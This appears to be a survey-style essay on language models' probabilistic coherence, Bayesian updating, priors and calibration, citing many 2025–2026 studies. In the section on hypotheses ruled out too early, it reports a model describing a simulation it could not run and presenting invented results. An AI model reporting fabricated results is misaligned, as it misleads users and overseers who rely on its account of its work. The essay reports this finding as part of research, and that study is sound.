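Here p_i is the probability the model states for event i, and b_i is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In the weather example, a stake of one half against each event guarantees a profit of 0.05. This is also the forecaster's distance from coherence, because the smallest change that would make her coherent is to lower each probability by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

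### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to forecasts of stock returns. They showed a model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. Alone or combined, these ranges give 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a large fall" or "anything except a large fall". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. The researchers collected 365,100 answers across 100 combinations of stock and date, 15 models and many variations of the prompt.

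In one especially incoherent case, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by about 0.033. Someone who staked a third of a unit on each of three bets at these probabilities could make a guaranteed profit of 0.011 units.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 probabilities was about 20 percentage points away from where any coherent forecaster could have put it. Rounding to four decimal places could account for only 0.00005. The models, which included recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, differed about a hundredfold in coherence but only slightly in accuracy, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

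Most of the further tests used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Its incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, so it was able to give consistent probabilities when it answered the questions together. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95 percent of its answers were identical across five repetitions.

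The wording of the prompt mattered much more. The researchers added short notes from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee. Most of the seven notes raised incoherence, and the worst raised it about tenfold. One of the two most damaging notes gave the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. This note has some relevance to the question, and it gives 70 percent for an event in one conversation and 70 percent for its opposite in another, so anyone who trusted it a little would become incoherent. That explanation doesn't apply to the phone battery note, which is irrelevant to the question.

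A summary of how often past returns fell into each range made the forecasts more coherent, but a relevant news headline or instructions for a sensible forecasting procedure made them much less coherent.

The measure doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers, so it also works on questions that nobody can settle yet. GPT-OSS-120B was three to four times as incoherent about a trading day two, five or ten years ahead as about the next day. Researchers could in principle run the same test on the size of the universe or the nature of consciousness.

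However, a model could pass that test and still have the flaw that worried Bostrom. Andrews and Sarkar note that dogmatism is "perfectly coherent", giving the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent. A machine that assigns probability 0 to an infinite universe and 1 to a finite one is also immune to a Dutch book, because those probabilities are consistent with each other.

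### Different conversations and different wordings

Incoherence was already common in older models. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested the probabilities that seven models gave to uncertain claims and to their negations. For 82 percent of the claims, GPT-4o's two probabilities added up to less than 95 percent or more than 105 percent.

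Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran similar checks on questions about future events. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbas by a certain date, and an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. It gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan, and an 88 percent chance that it would do neither. For almost every combination of model and rule, the model broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell to 10 percent of scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B.

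These rates count any violation, however small, and a few of the supposedly equivalent questions differ in meaning. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Neither point explains why the same model does much better within one conversation. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations share no lasting representation or, in other words, that no single stored set of probabilities produces all the answers.

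*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that learning from many writers could produce this pattern even in a perfectly trained network. Suppose half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and that 80 percent of the believers write formally while 80 percent of the deniers write casually. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 80 percent on a formal page and 20 percent on a casual one. A trader could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents by asking casually, sell it for 80 cents by asking formally, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

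Both probabilities are correct as predictions of what the page will say, so more data of the same kind would not remove the gap. Dragonevskiy accepts that a page's style is evidence about its author. But someone asking an assistant a question chooses the wording freely, and that choice carries no information about whether the claim is true. The proof applies to pretraining, and later training could in principle close the gap.

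In Dragonevskiy's measurements, small instruction-trained models gave different probabilities for the same statement when the question changed from a Russian yes-or-no format to an English true-or-false one. The average guaranteed profit from betting against the model was 0.15 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. The larger model's incoherence was concentrated on facts it had not learned well. It was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer.

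### Changing probabilities as evidence arrives

So far the tests have compared answers given on the same evidence. Bayes' rule also limits how probabilities may change. Before looking at the evidence, a Bayesian cannot expect to become more confident on average:

Σ_E P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H)

With the stranger's three coins, the chance of three heads was 5/12, and three heads would raise the probability of the two-headed coin to 4/5. Any tail would lower it to zero. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 5/12 × 4/5 + 7/12 × 0 = 1/3, which is the prior. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property. If a forecaster expects new evidence to raise or lower her probability on average, she should already have changed it.

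*Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's starting probability predicts the direction of its later change. If a model that starts by favouring a claim usually ends up favouring it more, its reasoning is reinforcing the prior. The study calls this belief entrenchment and finds it in several model families, on forecasting questions, debates from an online forum and reviews of scientific papers. Where correct answers were available, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. An entrenched model does not assign any claim zero probability, but it gives contrary evidence too little weight.

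Language models showed the same departure from Bayes' rule in more controlled tests. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments with simple random sequences in which language models violated the martingale property. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters received evidence over many turns of a conversation. Larger models accumulated the evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the correct posterior.

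Filbry and colleagues tested how much of the problem disappears when a model can reason at length before answering. Their first test was the game 20 Questions, with 40 animals as targets. The model proposed candidate animals, asked yes-or-no questions and judged how well each candidate fitted the answers so far. The researchers also collected its judgements of what the answer to each question would be for each animal, combined these by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with its judgements of fit. If the model gives an otter a probability of 0.9 of fitting the first answer and 0.8 of fitting the second, the otter's weight after both should be proportional to 0.72. The comparison tests whether the model's judgements are consistent with each other, even if they are wrong about the animals.

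The second test, ProteinWorld, has an external correct answer. A program generates eight kinds of protein with made-up names and gives each hidden attributes that vary at random around stated averages. The model reads these distributions and a prior, chooses among six experiments, sees the results and states a posterior. Because the proteins are fictional, the model cannot rely on memory.

In a smaller example, four proteins each start at 25 percent, and an experiment measures one attribute as −1.47. The bell curve formula gives this reading a density of 0.354 for the protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and almost zero for the other two. Because the priors are equal, the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7 percent. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64 percent and Nebulase 36 percent. With reasoning, it worked through the formula and gave the exact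 answer.

The full tests followed this pattern. Without reasoning, all five models moved far from the correct posteriors after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, the newer models were close to exact in the simple version of ProteinWorld. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the reasoning ran too long. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning also remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

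In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the posterior, and the only practical way to estimate it is to simulate many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly when it could only reason in words, but with a programming tool it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the right answer.

These results are strong evidence that current models can carry out Bayesian updating when someone sets the problem up for them. They are much weaker evidence about the models' own priors, because both tests fix the prior. In ProteinWorld the prior is given in the prompt, and in 20 Questions the scoring starts with equal weight on every candidate on the list, so a model with a terrible prior about the universe could get full marks on both.

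### Hypotheses ruled out too early

In one failure on the harder version of ProteinWorld, a model came close to creating its own dogmatic zero. In an example with four proteins, Gemini 2.5 Pro first described a simulation it could not run and reported invented results, which gave 85 percent to a protein whose correct posterior was 26 percent. Filbry and colleagues then told it to reason about the distributions without simulating.

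An experiment's result had made a positive value of one hidden attribute more likely. The model treated a positive value as required and assigned a probability of exactly zero to two proteins whose average value was negative. Their correct posteriors were 16 and 26 percent, so the model had ruled out hypotheses that together had a 42 percent chance of including the correct one. The error came from this shortcut in the model's reasoning, not from its prior.

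Filbry and colleagues mainly scored models by the KL divergence of the model's posterior from the correct one, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a hypothesis that is still possible. They replaced each zero with one in a million to keep the averages finite. The example with the two proteins shows that a capable model can wrongly rule out a hypothesis in this way, but we can't tell from the average scores how often models do so, because ordinary misjudgements of probability also raise those scores.

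Whether such a zero lasts depends on how people build the system around the model. In ProteinWorld, the model received the original prior and all the results at every step, so it could recalculate from scratch and bring a discarded protein back. An agent that kept only its latest probabilities, to save space in a long project, could not bring the protein back, because it would multiply all later evidence by zero.

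The design of the 20 Questions test shows one way around this. The model's list can't include every animal, and any animal missing from it has a probability of zero. Strict Bayesian updating could only shrink the list, so the model could never win if the target was missing at the start. Filbry and colleagues therefore had the model propose new animals after every answer, which deliberately breaks Bayes' rule. This is a small working version of Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might extend its list of possibilities as it goes. It works for animals because the model's training text covers nearly all of them, so the model only has to recall them. Adding a hypothesis that no one has thought of would be much harder.

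### Expectations that override the evidence

ProteinWorld avoids conflict with what a model learned in training, but other experiments create it deliberately. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on simple tasks with one right answer: counting repeated letters, decoding words whose letters had all been shifted along the alphabet, and forming acronyms from lists of words.

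The model favoured answers that are common in text. When counting, it did well on multiples of ten but got most other lengths wrong, and most numbers from 1 to 100 never appeared in its answers. On one cipher, it correctly decoded each of the seven letters of "infidel" but then answered "infield".

A strong prior can be reasonable when the evidence is unclear. If a network could not tell 29 letters from 30 or 31, and "30" was by far the most common of the three in text, 30 would be the best guess. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether the network already had the information needed for the right answer. They tried two remedies. One was adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and the other was fine-tuning the network on examples of the task that excluded the answers used for testing.

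| Task | Original accuracy | With the added instruction | After fine-tuning the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 99.9% |

Fine-tuning had the larger effect, but the instruction is clearer evidence of what the network could already do. Fine-tuning may teach some of the skill, whereas the added sentence contains no information about letters or acronyms. On two of the three tasks, then, the network could often have given the right answer but gave a more familiar one instead.

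Llama 3 8B is a small, old model, but the effect also appears in stronger models that take images as well as text. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked five leading models to count the legs. The models made no mistakes on ordinary pictures in the study, but were right only 2 percent of the time on the animals with an extra leg. Across all seven kinds of altered image, which included logos, flags and chessboards, about three quarters of the answers matched what prior knowledge would suggest.

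The pictures were clear enough that a simple classifier, using the output of the models' image-processing stage, could tell normal from altered leg counts with 95 percent accuracy. Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

Newer models do better but still have the problem. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on the normal images to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Of the models' wrong answers on altered images, 77 percent gave the usual count for that object. The models were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested several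 kinds of altered image and found that models did worst at counting.

Most of these results come from models with reasoning turned off. Alzahrani and colleagues also ran four open models with reasoning turned on, and these gained only about 4 percentage points. A warning that some images had been altered raised the average for all 16 models by about the same amount, to 53.8 percent.

Including worked examples in the prompt has had mixed results. It did not help the models that Vo and colleagues tested in 2025. But in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 16 examples with a balanced mix of answers raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters by 27 percentage points on altered images and 3 points on normal ones. Smaller models in the same family gained less. The studies used different models and different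 examples, so it is hard to say which accounts for the different results.

Wang and colleagues explain the gains with a mixture much like the mixture of writers in pretraining:

P(answer | image, examples) = Σ_s P(answer | image, s) × P(s | image, examples)

Here s is a way of answering, such as recalling how many legs a peacock has or counting the legs in the picture. Without examples, the model puts most of the weight on recalling, and the examples shift it towards counting. On this account, the error comes from the model's prior over ways of answering. A model can assign some probability to three-legged peacocks and still miss one in the picture, because it gives so little weight to counting.

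A few examples can overcome much of that kind of prior, so it is far from a dogmatic prior of zero. But all these remedies depend on someone already suspecting that the model's expectations are wrong. The researchers knew about the extra leg because they had added it. In Bostrom's cases, the designers may share the mistaken expectation, and would then have no reason to write the warning or choose the examples.

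### Incoherence as a protection against dogma

If a model's answers don't follow a single set of probabilities, perhaps it won't consistently assign zero to a hypothesis either. An assistant might give an infinite universe no chance under one wording of a question and 5 percent under another. If nine of ten wordings produced zero and the tenth produced 5 percent, the average would be 0.5 percent, which, unlike zero, evidence can raise. Incoherence would then work like Bostrom's mixture of priors.

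This protection is weakest where people need it most, against a dogma that holds under every wording. Such a dogma produces no incoherence, and averaging cannot correct it. The altered animals are an example. All five models in the 2025 tests usually gave the familiar answer, and repeating the tests changed their average accuracy by less than a percentage point. An assistant also acts within one conversation at a time, so if the wording there produces a probability of zero, the 5 percent it would have given under another wording does not affect what it does.

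Incoherence also makes a bad prior harder to find. An auditor could work out many of a coherent model's probabilities from a few answers, but a reassuring answer from an incoherent model during a test is weak evidence of how it will answer a differently worded question after release. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) likewise notes that knowing whether models update by Bayes' rule is important for governing them, though it adds that a coherent model would be harder to conceal information from. An incoherent model may still believe the probabilities it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, so a model may act on each of its conflicting answers in turn.

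The evidence favours the more worrying interpretation, and any protection that incoherence gives is unlikely to last. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested became far more consistent when they could reason or see related questions together, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the Dutch-book measure as a training signal.

Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model with a penalty for the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. Incoherence between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but two of the four runs went wrong. Some of the resulting probabilities settled near 50 percent for everything, while others became extreme and consistent with one another but no longer matched the facts. Even without this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored nearly perfectly on the main coherence measure while giving probabilities close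 to 0 or 1 on most questions. A model from another developer was confident mainly on questions where it had relevant facts.

Adding a reward for accuracy on known facts largely solved the problem in the small model, where eight of ten runs then met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. This remedy requires statements whose truth the trainer already knows. Many such statements exist about capital cities, but nobody can supply them for the hypotheses on Bostrom's list.

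## Calibration measured before and after post-training

Probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the world. Researchers usually test for this by measuring calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80 percent are true. The measurements partly support the common claim that base models are well calibrated and post-training makes them overconfident, which would mean that developers get a trustworthy prior from human text and then make it less reliable. But the results depend heavily on how researchers read a model's confidence and which questions they ask.

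### Expected calibration error

The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

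| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.21. The model's average confidence was 69 percent and its accuracy was 60 percent. That difference is only 9 points because underconfidence in the lower bins partly offsets overconfidence in the top one, whereas ECE counts both as error.

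The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Merging the top two bins lowers it to 0.17 without changing any answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note this problem in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They also note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. If the model in the table had given 60 percent confidence for each of its ten answers, its calibration would have been perfect, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

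Researchers therefore often report two other numbers, the Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The ten answers score 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every time. AUROC measures only ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the ten answers score 0.52.

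### Three ways to read a model's confidence

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability that the model assigns to an answer token such as "B". On an open question, the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so researchers ask the question many times and count how many answers mean the same thing. If 40 of 50 answers mean Paris, they take the model's confidence in that answer to be 80 percent. They can also prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

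Different ways of reading a model's confidence can give very different results. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models exam questions with proposed answers and measured how confident the models were in each answer. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 when they used the probability of the token "true", but 0.52 when they asked the model for a percentage. The good calibration of base models is in their token probabilities and does not extend to the confidence they state when asked.

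Agreement among answers has a weakness too, because it changes with the wording of the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases, such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Uncertainty measured across the paraphrases separated right answers from wrong ones better, without requiring more samples.

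The early findings came mostly from token probabilities. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true. According to Xie, Liu and Yao's *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the probabilities the models assigned were informative, and their calibration improved when the prompt included more examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback had harmed the model's calibration. The same year, other researchers found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained this way, while the reverse was true of base models. Later work found that stated confidence was also too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty.

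### Why next-token training calibrates meanings

It is not obvious why pretraining should calibrate a model's answers to open questions, since log loss scores tokens and not meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Suppose that on a large group of questions a base model gives its favourite answer 70 percent, counting every wording, and that this answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The part of its average log loss that comes from dividing probability between the favourite and everything else is

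−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence in its top answer to 60 percent on all these questions, its average loss would fall to 0.673 without it learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn. This is plausible and has some theoretical support, but it has not been proved for real networks.

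Whether an adjustment is easy to learn depends on how a network writes. It has to lower the chance of an answer that means Paris by changing the probabilities of single tokens, starting with the first. Let g be the chance that an answer will end up meaning Paris once it has begun with a certain token. To bring Paris down from 70 to 60 percent, the network must multiply each token's probability by a factor proportional to

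1 − g + 0.64 × g

where 0.64 is the new odds, 3 to 2, divided by the old odds, 7 to 3. The token "Paris", with g at 1, then loses a seventh of its probability, and "Rome", with g at 0, gains a third. "The" could begin either answer. If its g is 0.7, the same as before the model wrote anything, its probability does not change. The network can only do this if it knows roughly what it is going to say before saying it. It does not need to know the right answer.

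This leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training on anything other than log loss may break the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning may also break it, because a model cannot predict its final answer before working through a hard problem. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on trivia, obscure facts and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.

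Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated, since an inaccurate model can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability over many answers. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Three versions of one Mistral model help to separate the causes. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two answers people preferred.

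Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. If 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the same number and the rest scatter over many others, its confidence, measured as the share of attempts that agree, is 60 percent. Yet the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this explanation of calibration does not cover how people normally use them.

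### What post-training does to the numbers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They measured each model's confidence from its answer tokens.

| Model | ECE of the base model | ECE after post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
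| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The average rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points. The chat format added only about 0.03, since most of the increase remained when the researchers prompted the post-trained models exactly like the base models.

A simple case shows why reinforcement learning on correctness would do this. Suppose a model has learned that answer A is right 60 percent of the time on some type of question and B is right otherwise. It answers A with probability q and gets a reward of 1 when it is right. Its expected reward is

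0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

which is highest when q is 1. Log loss would have been lowest at 0.6. A charge for moving away from the old model helps less than one might hope. At the price used in the earlier example of confident and hesitant answers, the difference in reward of 0.2 would still take the probability of A from 60 to about 99 percent.

Answering A every time is reasonable, just as a student who has to pick one answer in an exam should pick the likelier one. But after reinforcement learning, q describes what the model will do, so it is a mistake to keep reading it as a degree of belief. The network may still represent the 60 percent somewhere else, or the model may have lost it.

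Training on approval pushes models toward overconfidence more directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the models that stand in for human raters tend to give confident answers high scores whether or not they are right. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model to guess.

To compare the training methods directly, Xie and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same seven tasks by supervised fine-tuning, by GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning), and by DPO.

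| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning at Qwen's developer, so the difference between 0.034 and 0.135 does not measure the harm that reinforcement learning does. The new round of reinforcement learning slightly lowered the model's calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which brought the model's accuracy closer to its excessive confidence. The experiment is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, but the three Mistral versions are better evidence that preference training breaks it.

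### Answers presented as the model's own

Post-trained models also express more confidence in an answer when they appear to have given it themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each of their six chat models a question and a possible answer, placing the identically worded answer in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's. When it appeared as the assistant's, average confidence was higher by 16 percentage points when measured by token probability, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

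The effect suggests a simple remedy, which is to paste a model's answer back to it as though the user had written it and then ask how likely the answer is to be right. This lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The test somewhat overstates the benefit. The models had to judge all four options for every question, so only a quarter of the answers were right, and almost anything that lowered confidence in all of them would have reduced the error. Still, the difference in confidence is real, and a developer who asks a model to check its own work gets a more lenient check than one who hides its source.

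### Repairs through training

The most successful repair in these experiments is a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers. Training on the original answers to a set of school mathematics problems cut the model's accuracy from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, while training on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6 percent.

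The repair also made the model's confidence more useful in one application, where the model looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, its confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which it looked up documents from just 25 to 31 percent. Afterwards, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 percent. With a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up documents for 58 percent of the questions and got 95 percent of the benefit of doing so for all of them. However, the repair used examples from the same seven tasks as the tests, so it is unclear how well it would work on other kinds of question.

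A developer can also make stated confidence part of the reward. If a model states a confidence c in an answer whose real chance of being right is a, its expected Brier penalty is

a × (1 − c)² + (1 − a) × c² = (c − a)² + a × (1 − a)

The second term does not depend on c, so the model does best by stating c = a. When a is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.24 for stating 60 percent. A reward for correctness alone is the same for both. Such a reward needs a known right answer for every training question, as supervised fine-tuning does.

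van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, tried to do without right answers. Their method produces ten lines of reasoning for each question, ranks them by how decisively the model favours its final answer over the next most likely one, and trains the model to prefer the more decisive lines. On an easy science test, the ECE of a small Gemma 2 model fell from 16.1 to 5.1 percent. On a test of common sense, that of Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 25.1 to 19.6 percent. There was little or no improvement on arithmetic.

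These figures do not show that rewarding confidence reduces overconfidence, which would be a surprising result. Gemma already got 97 percent of the science questions right, so it can't have been overconfident by more than about 3 points overall. Nearly all of its calibration error must have been underconfidence, which rewarding confidence would reduce. Phi-2's accuracy rose by nearly 7 points, enough to account for the whole fall in its calibration error. The method also has no outside check, so training a model on its own confidence will tend to entrench its confident mistakes.

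### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

Most of these experiments used small open models, and developers publish little about the calibration of their best models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Developers do report how often their models make false statements. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra at 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model is better calibrated, because a model that makes few errors could still be certain of each one.

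Results from outside tests are mixed. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private and asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The one human tester, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Always answering with 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so it is no longer safe to assume that a leading model is overconfident.

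The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models available in June 2026 were overconfident at this task, by as much as 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was overconfident by 0.1 points. But on the question-answering tasks in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same tasks but became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the relevant evidence.

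A related system did far worse when it had to predict its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate that chance for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 62 percent, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine in three weeks, a remarkable result but far fewer than it had predicted, which gave an ECE of 0.51.

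A calibrated forecaster's estimates would also hold for the problems it rates highly, so letting the model choose the problems does not excuse the result. The model's estimates ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. But stated confidence does not always give a useful ranking. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged which answer came from a teenager. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated or negatively related to whether the judgement was right. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the stated number mostly reflected which model had produced it.

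### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events are a stricter test, because no model can have read the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

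AI systems matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. A separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses current human forecasts, had a similar result. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 20 points per question behind professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in the summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

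These results show that post-trained models can sometimes assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events. They are weaker evidence about the prior of a single model. Cassi's system searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models, so part of its success comes from looking things up and averaging. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that ordinary models are about six months behind such specialised systems.

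Alexander also describes possible limits to this success. About a year earlier, the institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and AI solved one by November. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that past frequencies are a poor guide to AI progress, though a single miss at 5 percent proves little.

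### Rare claims and questions without answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) barely reflects the mistakes that Bostrom feared. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 strange claims a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, and one of them turns out to be true. The model's odds were too low by a factor of about a million, but its ECE is only 0.001, because its average confidence was almost zero and 0.1 percent of the claims were true. That ECE is far better than any model in these studies achieved. To confirm directly, with 95 percent confidence, that such claims come true no more than once in a billion times, researchers would need to check about three billion independent claims with known answers and find that every one was false.

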